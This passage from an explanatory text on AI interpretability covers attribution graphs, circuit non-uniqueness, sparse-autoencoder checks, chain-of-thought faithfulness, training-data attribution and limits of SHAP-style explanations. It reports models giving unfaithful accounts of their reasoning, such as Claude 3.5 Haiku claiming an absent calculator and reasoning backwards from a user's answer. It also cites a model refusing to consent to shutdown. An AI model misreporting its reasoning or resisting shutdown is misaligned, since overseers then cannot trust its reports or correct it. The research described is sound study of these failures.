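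The transcoder also reproduces the MLPs imperfectly, with a normalised error of 21.7% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model, without error nodes or fixed attention. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the replacement chose the same next token only half the time. For one prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, error nodes made up almost all of the graph for the disguised words, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

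A third gap is that a standard graph includes only active features and leaves out inactive ones, which can also matter to an explanation. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and recognising a familiar name switches them off. To explain why the model invents an answer, we need to know why those features were off.

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Outsiders can therefore test the method, though not on Haiku, whose weights are not public.

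### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that produces some behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one circuit and one interpretation of it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

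The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the researchers found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations in terms of logical steps, or 45,543 in all. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could be carrying out their steps. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, with some for each algorithm. Most of these accounts were incompatible with one another.

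So an intervention can rule out a wrong explanation, as it did for the two loan networks, but still leave several others. Choosing the simplest one didn't solve this problem, because several could be equally simple.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. The first is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful, because someone who wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. This is a good defence of the addition study's practical claims, such as which features to suppress to change the last digit, but a weaker defence of the claim that the graph is the one correct account of how Haiku adds.

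The other reply is that tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when one network had to learn several tasks, at least up to four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these networks and does far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

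They suggest stricter tests, including one that requires an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that all performed a simple task with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Finding a circuit in one model is therefore weak evidence about another model that behaves identically. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit that a search method returned.

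### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by randomising a network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They used Pythia, a family of language models with public weights, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from randomised models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

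The paper suggests that text itself may be the reason. Most words are absent from most passages, and a random network can preserve that pattern, so an autoencoder finds features that respond to particular words. These features are easy to describe, but they don't show anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words than features from random models, which mostly responded to one or a few. The description scores did not reflect this difference, and they distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that features from trained models are meaningless.

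In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In some versions they fixed the feature directions at random values or kept them close to random starting points, and in another they fixed the patterns that determine when features activate.

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
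|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

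These results do not carry over directly to the addition study, which used a transcoder and checked its features on all 10,000 sums instead of relying on description scores. But the last row of the table is a reason for caution about interventions too. If partly random features change the output just as well, a successful change does not prove that the researchers have found the units the model itself uses. The experiments on 36 + 59 show that certain directions affect the last digit, but they are weaker evidence that "6 + 9" is one of those units.

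### Written reasoning as a self-report

Haiku described its method after it had answered. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. It is still a self-report, and it may omit or misstate what produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the root of 64, as it described in its written steps, and it got 8 whatever answer the user suggested. In the other two examples, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. In the other, it had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the prompt included an answer of 4 that the user had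 supposedly worked out by hand. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one.

These were artificial examples, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Larger studies test self-reports without looking inside the model. They add a hint to a question, pick out the cases where the hint changes the answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

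Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a different set of hints and found an acknowledgment rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The rate evidently depends so much on the hint that no single percentage can describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

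*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though less often in models trained to reason. Mentioning a hint is a low standard for faithfulness, since a model could mention it and still misdescribe everything else it did.

Researchers have tested written reasoning more directly by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and then checking whether the answer changed. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the answer depended on the written step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have computed it another way, as Haiku did when it added 36 and 59 without carrying the 1.

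## Tracing an output to training data

Lindsey and colleagues think Claude 3.5 Haiku describes carrying the 1 because it learned from human-written text how to explain addition. Checking a claim like this requires access to the training text, which companies often keep private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches this data for passages that match the model's output.

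An example-based explanation points to particular examples instead of features. Some methods, such as OLMoTrace, look for training examples that resemble the output. Others estimate which training examples changed the output, and these can be very different from the ones that resemble it.

### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search with five steps:

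1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data and that isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the stretches with the rarest wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. To measure rarity, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the stretch, which favours long and unusual phrases.
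3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well they match the user's prompt and the whole reply, using a standard keyword-search formula called BM25.

For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the tool searches the data from every training stage, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 replies averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

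The search is fast because its index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. For each starting point in the reply, the tool finds where the rest of the reply would belong in this list. The longest match must be next to that place, just as the dictionary words that share the most opening letters with a misspelt word are next to where it would go.

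### Why a match is not a cause

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. A reader can open these pages and judge whether they are reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as causes of the output, or even as evidence supporting it. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she found the connection intuitive.

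The model might have written the same sentence without any of the matching pages, because many other pages probably give the same fact in different words. A match may also be in a part of the reply that matters little. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in its written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are usually short, which may account for some of the difference, but the matches still show little about why the model decided as it did.

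### Leaving an example out

A training example's causal effect on an output is how the output would have differed if the example had been left out of training. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by removing the example, training the model again and comparing the outputs. This is easy for a very small model, but repeating it for each of 3.2 billion documents is infeasible.

Suppose a lender has records of five past borrowers, two who defaulted (labelled 0) and three who repaid (labelled 1). Its model predicts the mean of these labels, 3/5 = 0.6, for every applicant.

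| Label removed | New prediction | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0 | (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.12 |

The last column comes from an influence function, which estimates the change without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this technique from statistics into modern machine learning. Imagine that each example has a weight of 1 and that removing it means reducing the weight to 0. The influence function measures how fast the output changes as the weight starts to fall, then assumes that the rate stays the same all the way to 0. This makes it a first-order estimate, meaning that it replaces a curve with a straight line:

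change from removing an example ≈ (1/n) × gradient of the output × H⁻¹ × gradient of the example's loss

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss is the model's error on the example. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss, which reflects how sharply error on the other examples rises when the model changes.

The mean is the prediction with the smallest average squared error, so the loss for one borrower is (prediction − label)². Its gradient is 2 × (prediction − label) and its curvature is 2. The output is the prediction itself, so its gradient is 1. This gives:

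- removing a 1: 1/5 × 1 × 1/2 × 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.08
- removing a 0: 1/5 × 1 × 1/2 × 2 × (0.6 − 0) = +0.12

Both estimates have the right sign but are a fifth too small. If a borrower who repaid has weight w, the prediction is (2 + w)/(4 + w). Its slope rises from 0.08 to 0.125 as w falls from 1 to 0, but the straight-line estimate assumes it stays at 0.08. With 5,000 borrowers instead of five, the error would be only 0.02%.

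A Newton step corrects the estimate by using the curvature of the loss on the four remaining examples. Here, that means dividing by 4 instead of 5, which gives the exact changes, −0.10 and +0.15. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds up such steps to estimate the effect of removing a whole group. The sum can still be inaccurate when the group makes up much of the data. Removing all three 1s lowers the prediction by 0.6, but the influence estimates add up to −0.24 and the Newton steps to −0.30.

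Even exact leave-one-out results can miss the combined effect of several records. Suppose the new lender approves everyone when the prediction is at least 0.5. Removing any one record leaves the decision unchanged, but removing two of the 1s (borrowers who repaid) lowers the prediction to 1/3, so the lender refuses everyone.

### How well the estimates match retraining

The formula assumes that training has found the one set of weights with the lowest loss. Neural network training usually stops before reaching such a point, and there may be many such points. The formula also describes a model that starts from its final weights and adjusts to the missing example, not one trained again from scratch. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies incomplete training and the assumption that the model starts from its final weights as two large sources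 of error.

Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a network that recognised handwritten digits. Across the 100 examples estimated to have the most influence, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its final weights, which suited the method.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first such study of large language models, and it estimated influences in models with up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining was too expensive to use as a check, so the researchers compared their estimates with how the finished model would change if they pushed it to do better on one example while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they had been. The estimates correlated with this substitute in small networks and in a language model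 with 810 million parameters. The researchers acknowledged that, in neural networks, influence functions poorly match the effect of leaving an example out and retraining, and they did not test how well their substitute reflects training.

Retraining gives noisy results. Networks start from random weights and see their examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. In a small network trained on data about concrete, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found almost no correlation in single runs between the predicted and actual effects of leaving out one training example. A correlation appeared only after averaging over many runs.

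In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoided this noise by fixing the random choices and predicting how one specific model would have turned out with different data. They also calculated the slope exactly by working back through every step of training. When they removed random 1% subsets of an image network's training data, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for the best older methods. When they removed instruction-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing.

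MAGIC is also a first-order estimate, so the older methods probably failed mainly because they approximated the slope badly. MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the examples' weights must not change the slope abruptly, so many standard training procedures need adjusting first. It also requires a separate pass back through training for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to handle many outputs at once. The Gemma result concerns instruction tuning, so it doesn't show that anyone can trace an output through the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

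In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the approximations that need less compute on pretraining, using small language models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, they measured what share of the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence were among the removed ones. The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself" and at most 35% for facts. BM25 found the sentences with words like "himself" perfectly.

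A sentence outside the removed set could still have helped. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Facts also proved hard to remove. Leaving out the sentences that linked the two names in a fact lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, from about 20%. One reason is that removing "Warsaw" also removed a wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

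In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on documents containing invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues had used, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 stayed accurate because the invented names were easy to search for.

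Much of the problem was that the methods averaged over every token in a document, although only a few tokens stated the fact. The usual training loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If the model gives the right token a probability of p, the gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, so a token predicted at 99% counts for a hundredth of what it would without the factor. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its top tokens alone, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

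The test measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. This differs slightly from measuring how much the output would change if one document were left out of training. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may change almost nothing, so a low influence score for each could be correct.

### Copyright, data errors and the origin of a behaviour

In a copyright dispute, OLMoTrace can show that the training data included a text and that the output repeats some of its wording. The search requires access to the training data, and finding no match does not rule out copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often fails to find the source of a longer piece of code once someone renames its variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

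Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. Dividing payments among authors by exact leave-one-out effects could also be unfair. If 50 books taught a model the same thing, each author might receive almost nothing because removing one book would change little, even though the model could not have learned it if all 50 were removed.

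The case for using these methods to find data errors is stronger, because people can check the suspicious examples themselves. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter. Inspecting emails in order of influence found the errors faster than inspecting them at random or in order of training loss.

Researchers trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the remaining four had returned, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test data. The model's weight for being a child did not stand out, because 14 other features had larger weights. But when the researchers traced one of these errors to the training data, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

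Exact matches can also help find errors in training data. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* reports that Ai2 used OLMoTrace to trace a model's false claim that its knowledge ended in August 2023 to data from a late stage of training, which helped Ai2 improve a later model.

The origin of a behaviour is harder to establish. Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For their largest model, the most influential passage was from a story in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The passage shared few words with the reply, so a search for exact matches would probably have missed it. The researchers took results like this as a sign that such replies imitate similar behaviour in the training text rather than come from sophisticated planning. The story is a plausible source but not a proven one,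 because they searched only part of the training data and studied models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

### Training history and the current input

Leave-one-out retraining changes the training data and keeps the input the same, while SHAP and counterfactual explanations change the input and keep the model the same. Knowing the effect of one change can tell us little about the effect of the other. If Ana applied to the new lender, retraining would show exactly how each of the five records affected her prediction of 0.6, but not whether the model had used her income or savings. The model used neither, and Ben would get the same prediction with the same five influences.

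In an example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem. One line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in its training data. The model could have recalled the line or done the calculation.

Influence estimates can provide evidence about whether a model memorised an output from a single source. In the eight cases for which Grosse and colleagues plotted the distribution of influence, they estimated that adding another copy of any one passage would multiply the output's probability by less than 2.7. They concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many passages, which counts against memorisation of one source. But many passages can teach a model a method as well as an answer, and influence estimates don't show which method it uses on a new problem. Finding that out requires tracing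 the model's circuits, as researchers did when Haiku added 36 and 59.

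## What explanations of single decisions reveal about the whole model

Suppose a model has one feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the model's scores for them are 0, 50 and 100. SHAP compares a score with the average score and, with one feature, attributes the whole difference to it. When the feature is 1, its SHAP value is 50 − 50 = 0, even though changing the feature to 0 or 2 would change the score by 50 points.

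A model that always gives 50 and a model with the scores reversed would produce the same explanation:

| Feature value | Rising model | Constant model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| SHAP value at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who receives a score of 50 and a SHAP value of 0 can't tell which model produced them, so they don't know whether to raise the feature, lower it or leave it alone.

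Two models can also behave identically near an input but have different SHAP values there. Suppose the feature can take a fourth value, 3, as often as the others. If the rising model outputs 250 at 3, the average score is 100 and the SHAP value at 1 is −50. If it outputs −150, the average is 0 and the SHAP value at 1 is +50. In both cases, moving from 1 to 2 adds 50 points.

### The impossibility theorem

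Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole family of attribution methods has this problem. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
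- *A rich enough model class*: the models that might have produced the score include some that behave in any given way near the input and follow a few straight lines elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of reasonable size meet the third. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously and that the baseline includes values some distance from the input. Much like the example with its fourth value, the proof fixes how the model behaves near the input, then chooses its scores further away so that the average produces any desired attribution.

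The theorem concerns a user who relies on the attribution alone to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with a feature and one that falls. The user's chance of recognising a rising model and their chance of recognising a falling one, each for the model on which they do worst, add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin (50% and 50%) or always answering "rising" (100% and 0%) already reaches that total, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, so people who use SHAP aren't necessarily wrong half the time on the models they actually meet.

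One consequence is that attributions are an unreliable guide to recourse. Imagine a second lender whose scores depend on income and savings in an unusual way:

| Income | Savings | Original lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| 0 | 1 (Ana) | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 (Ben) | 20 | −10 |

The average score is 50 at both lenders. At the second lender, people with low incomes average 15 and people with savings average 45. Adding Ana's income first changes the expected score by 15 − 50 = −35, and adding it after her savings changes it by 40 − 45 = −5, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, −20. The same calculation gives +10 for her savings. Ana therefore gets the same score and the same SHAP values from both lenders. If her income were high, the original lender would give her the loan, but the second would score her at 50 and still refuse her.

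It also follows that an attribution of zero does not guarantee that a model ignores a feature it ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. That conclusion may be right, but the Shapley values do not establish it.

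The plain gradient does better on the narrow task of showing whether a small enough change to a feature would affect the score. It does this reliably because it doesn't depend on scores far from the input.

### Attributions tested on trained networks

Attributions can mislead on average as well as in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues show this with models too simple for their theorem to cover, such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is −0.9 or 0.9 with equal probability. The slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.19a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens about 31% of the time.

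The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They established the right answers by shifting one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, perhaps because networks trained on tables can be quite simple. No method did much better than guessing on the images, but each feature there was a single pixel, so the result is only weak evidence about heat maps of larger regions.

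A user who can run the model can test whether a feature affects the output without any attribution, by trying nearby values. Suppose the question is whether a 5% change in a feature can change the output by 1%, and the output never changes by more than the input does. By the paper's formula, running the model at five random nearby values would detect such an effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a watermark of ten pixels would need about 20,000.

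### Informative explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study what a recipient can learn about a model from any kind of local explanation, including anchors and counterfactuals. They represent what the recipient already knows as a class of functions to which the model must belong. They then make two sets:

1. the functions in the class that give the right score for this input
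2. the functions in the first set for which the explanation would also be correct.

An explanation is *trivial* if the two sets are the same, so that it rules nothing out. It is *informative* if the second set is less complex than the first. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well the functions in a set can match random labels. One draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and calculates

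the largest value, over all functions g in the set, of (1/n) × sum of label × g(input)

The complexity is the average of this result over many draws.

For the three one-feature models with n = 1, an input of 0 or 2 gives a largest value of 100 when the label is +1 and 0 when it is −1, which average 50. An input of 1 gives 50 and −50, which average 0. The complexity is therefore (50 + 0 + 50)/3, or about 33. The SHAP value at 1 rules out none of the three models, so the complexity stays the same. Learning that the score rises by 50 per step would leave only one model, with a complexity of 0.

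An explanation can be faithful and still trivial, as when a lender explains a score of 40 by repeating that the score is 40. An explanation can also rule out some models without being informative. A decision tree's score is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at a particular input therefore rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at that input.

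The table summarises the main results, using the independent version of SHAP.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
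| Anchor without exceptions | – | it covers a real share of the population, even for trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or slopes are limited and the new score is known |
| The closest input with a different decision | – | always, for the classes studied |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP uses scores from across the population. But SHAP values for one person depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with that person. If every feature is a precise measurement, almost nobody else shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore treat almost everyone else in any way and still produce the same SHAP values for this person. Collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative on its own.

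The last two rows differ because the closest counterfactual also guarantees that every nearer input gets the original decision, so it describes a whole region. Practical methods search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so their results usually belong in the row above.

### Explanations that hold for a region

A provider can make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds for more than one input. An anchor without exceptions does this. Günther and colleagues prove that, as long as slopes are limited, a gradient is informative if the provider also certifies how slowly it changes within some distance of the input. A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), turns this idea into a document for people who receive decisions.

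In a hypothetical example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old a loan and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people similar advice. All three assumptions can be false even if the counterfactual is correct and a $14,000 balance would have got her the loan, and she has no way of knowing whether they are.

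An explanation card states which of these assumptions hold. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, the researchers produced a card that advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. The applicant also learns that

- more savings would work too
- the advice fails if they open a checking account
- housing and other loans make no difference
- a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision.

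The card also describes the group to whom the same advice applies: people under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 Deutschmarks. This is much more useful than the counterfactual alone. A decision tree is an easy case because its splits already divide applicants into regions, each with a single decision. Certifying a useful region for a large neural network is likely to be much harder.

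### Worst cases and prior knowledge

Even if these negative results concern only worst cases, an attribution needs a check that the method works on the model it explains. The gradient passed such a check for some of the networks trained on tables. A lender is unlikely to use the second scoring formula, which gives people with high incomes 70 fewer points if they have savings, but someone who receives an attribution without a check can't tell from the numbers whether the model is one of the bad cases. The provider need not be dishonest for this problem to arise, since developers debugging their own models face it too.

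People also often know more about a model than the theorems assume. If Ana knew that the lender's formula simply adds points for each entry, and that half the applicants have a high income and half have savings, she could recover the whole formula from one explanation. Her low income gets −20 compared with the average, so a high income must be worth 40 points more than a low one. Her savings get +10, so they are worth 20. District gets 0, so it doesn't affect the score. Since 20 of her 40 points come from savings, the starting value is 20. The same knowledge would let her rule out the second lender's formula.

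Günther and colleagues agree that prior knowledge can make an explanation informative, and their definition includes such knowledge, but not all of it helps. Suppose a recipient knows that the score always stays within one point of a straight line. Tiny, steep ripples in the score could still give it almost any gradient at a particular input, so the gradient would remain uninformative. This reply therefore works for models whose form the recipient knows, but a borrower usually has to take the lender's word for that form.

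A third defence is that SHAP is exact for additive models, which sum one curve per feature. For these models, each SHAP value in the independent version equals the height of that feature's curve at the person's value, minus the curve's average height. SHAP therefore correctly describes how the features contributed to one score, but it isn't a guide to other values, because a curve's height at one point doesn't determine the rest of the curve. The rising, constant and falling models are all additive, and SHAP describes each of them correctly at the value 1. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if the curves can be arbitrarily complicated. Ana could recover the loan formula because each of its features has only two values.

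### Auditing a provider's explanations

A model card or a promise that a model is simple helps only if it is true. Providers control both the model and the explanation method, and they can make explanations look harmless. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether outsiders could detect bad explanations by pooling all the explanations they receive.

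An auditor sees a random sample of people, the decision about each one and the explanation each received, but cannot run the model on new inputs. Each explanation consists of a region of inputs around the person's own and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. The auditor wants to estimate how many people received a rule that disagrees with the model too often within its region.

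The number of explained decisions the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. The anchor "the lender refuses anyone with a low income" covers half the loan applicants, so the auditor could test it on about 50 people in a sample of 100. If a region covers one person in a million, the auditor would need about a million decisions to expect one other person in it.

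Regions can easily be that small when there are many features. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than a billionth.

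The lower bound is also a worst case. For every auditor, there is some model and explanation method on which they would probably fail, so auditors may do better on ordinary models. The researchers also prove that auditing works if the regions are reasonably large, and they think anchors for tabular data with few features could meet this condition. SHAP values fall outside their framework because they don't come with a region in which to check them.

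Even a successful audit would meet only a minimum standard, since a rule can match the model's decisions and still mislead people in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users and campaign groups who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model deserves trust. They call for auditors with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. Permission just to run the model could help a great deal. An auditor could change Ana's income to a high one, submit her application to the second lender, and learn in one attempt that it would still refuse her.

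### When a global explanation is easier to find

A regulator who wants to understand the whole model could ask for a global explanation directly, which is also easier to compute in some settings. One kind of global explanation is a small set of features that usually determines the decision. The set's *relevance* is the probability that the model makes the same decision about two random people who match on those features. Local relevance is the same probability when one of the two people is fixed.

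The stricter lender approves only applicants with both a high income and savings. The table compares global relevance with local relevance for an applicant with a high income but no savings.

| Features that must match | Local relevance | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 62.5% |
| income | 50% | 75% |
| income and savings | 100% | 100% |

This lender refuses three quarters of all applicants but only half of those with high incomes. Matching on income therefore makes this high-income applicant's refusal harder to predict, although it makes decisions easier to predict on average. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove that adding a feature can lower local relevance but never global relevance, which makes it easier to search for a small global set. They show that, for a fixed dataset, an efficient algorithm can find a global set within a constant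 factor of the smallest possible size, even for a neural network. No such guarantee is possible for local sets.

The advantage depends on averaging. Under a stricter definition, the chosen features must determine the decision for every input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that under this definition global sets are harder to select than local ones in linear models, given standard assumptions about computation.

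Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, extend the favourable result from a fixed dataset to all possible inputs. They count approval as +1 and refusal as −1, and show that

global relevance = ½ × (1 + average of squared group means)

where each group contains the people who match on the chosen features, and larger groups count for more. For the stricter lender and income, the group means are −1 and 0, so the relevance is ½ × (1 + ½) = 75%.

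Their algorithm runs the model on many chosen inputs and estimates which combinations of features account for its decisions. With high probability, it finds a set whose relevance is within a chosen margin of the best possible for its size. It runs in manageable time if the set is small and each feature has few values. A simpler greedy method adds the single most helpful feature at each step, so it can miss interactions such as a × b, as can the usual algorithm for fitting surrogate trees.

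On nine real datasets with up to 20 features, the new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy method. For a neural network trained on German credit data, the best three features were whether applicants had a checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months and whether savings were below 100 Deutschmarks. Two random applicants who matched on all three got the same decision about 75% of the time. This figure would be at least 50% even if applicants were not matched on any features, so these three leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained.

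In practice, the new algorithm improved little on the greedy method. The greedy method's relevance was never more than 1.8 percentage points below the best, and it took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm needed up to 41 minutes to find five features. The guarantee in these experiments was also loose, allowing an error of 35 percentage points, although the actual results were far better.

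Koriche and Bounia also assume that features are statistically independent, and they acknowledge that this does not capture the complex dependencies in real data. Income and district in the loan data violate this assumption completely. Among the original lender's real applicants, two people from the same district always get the same decision, so district has a relevance of 100%. If district were independent of income, its relevance would be 50%, because the formula does not use district.

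## What European law asks for after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

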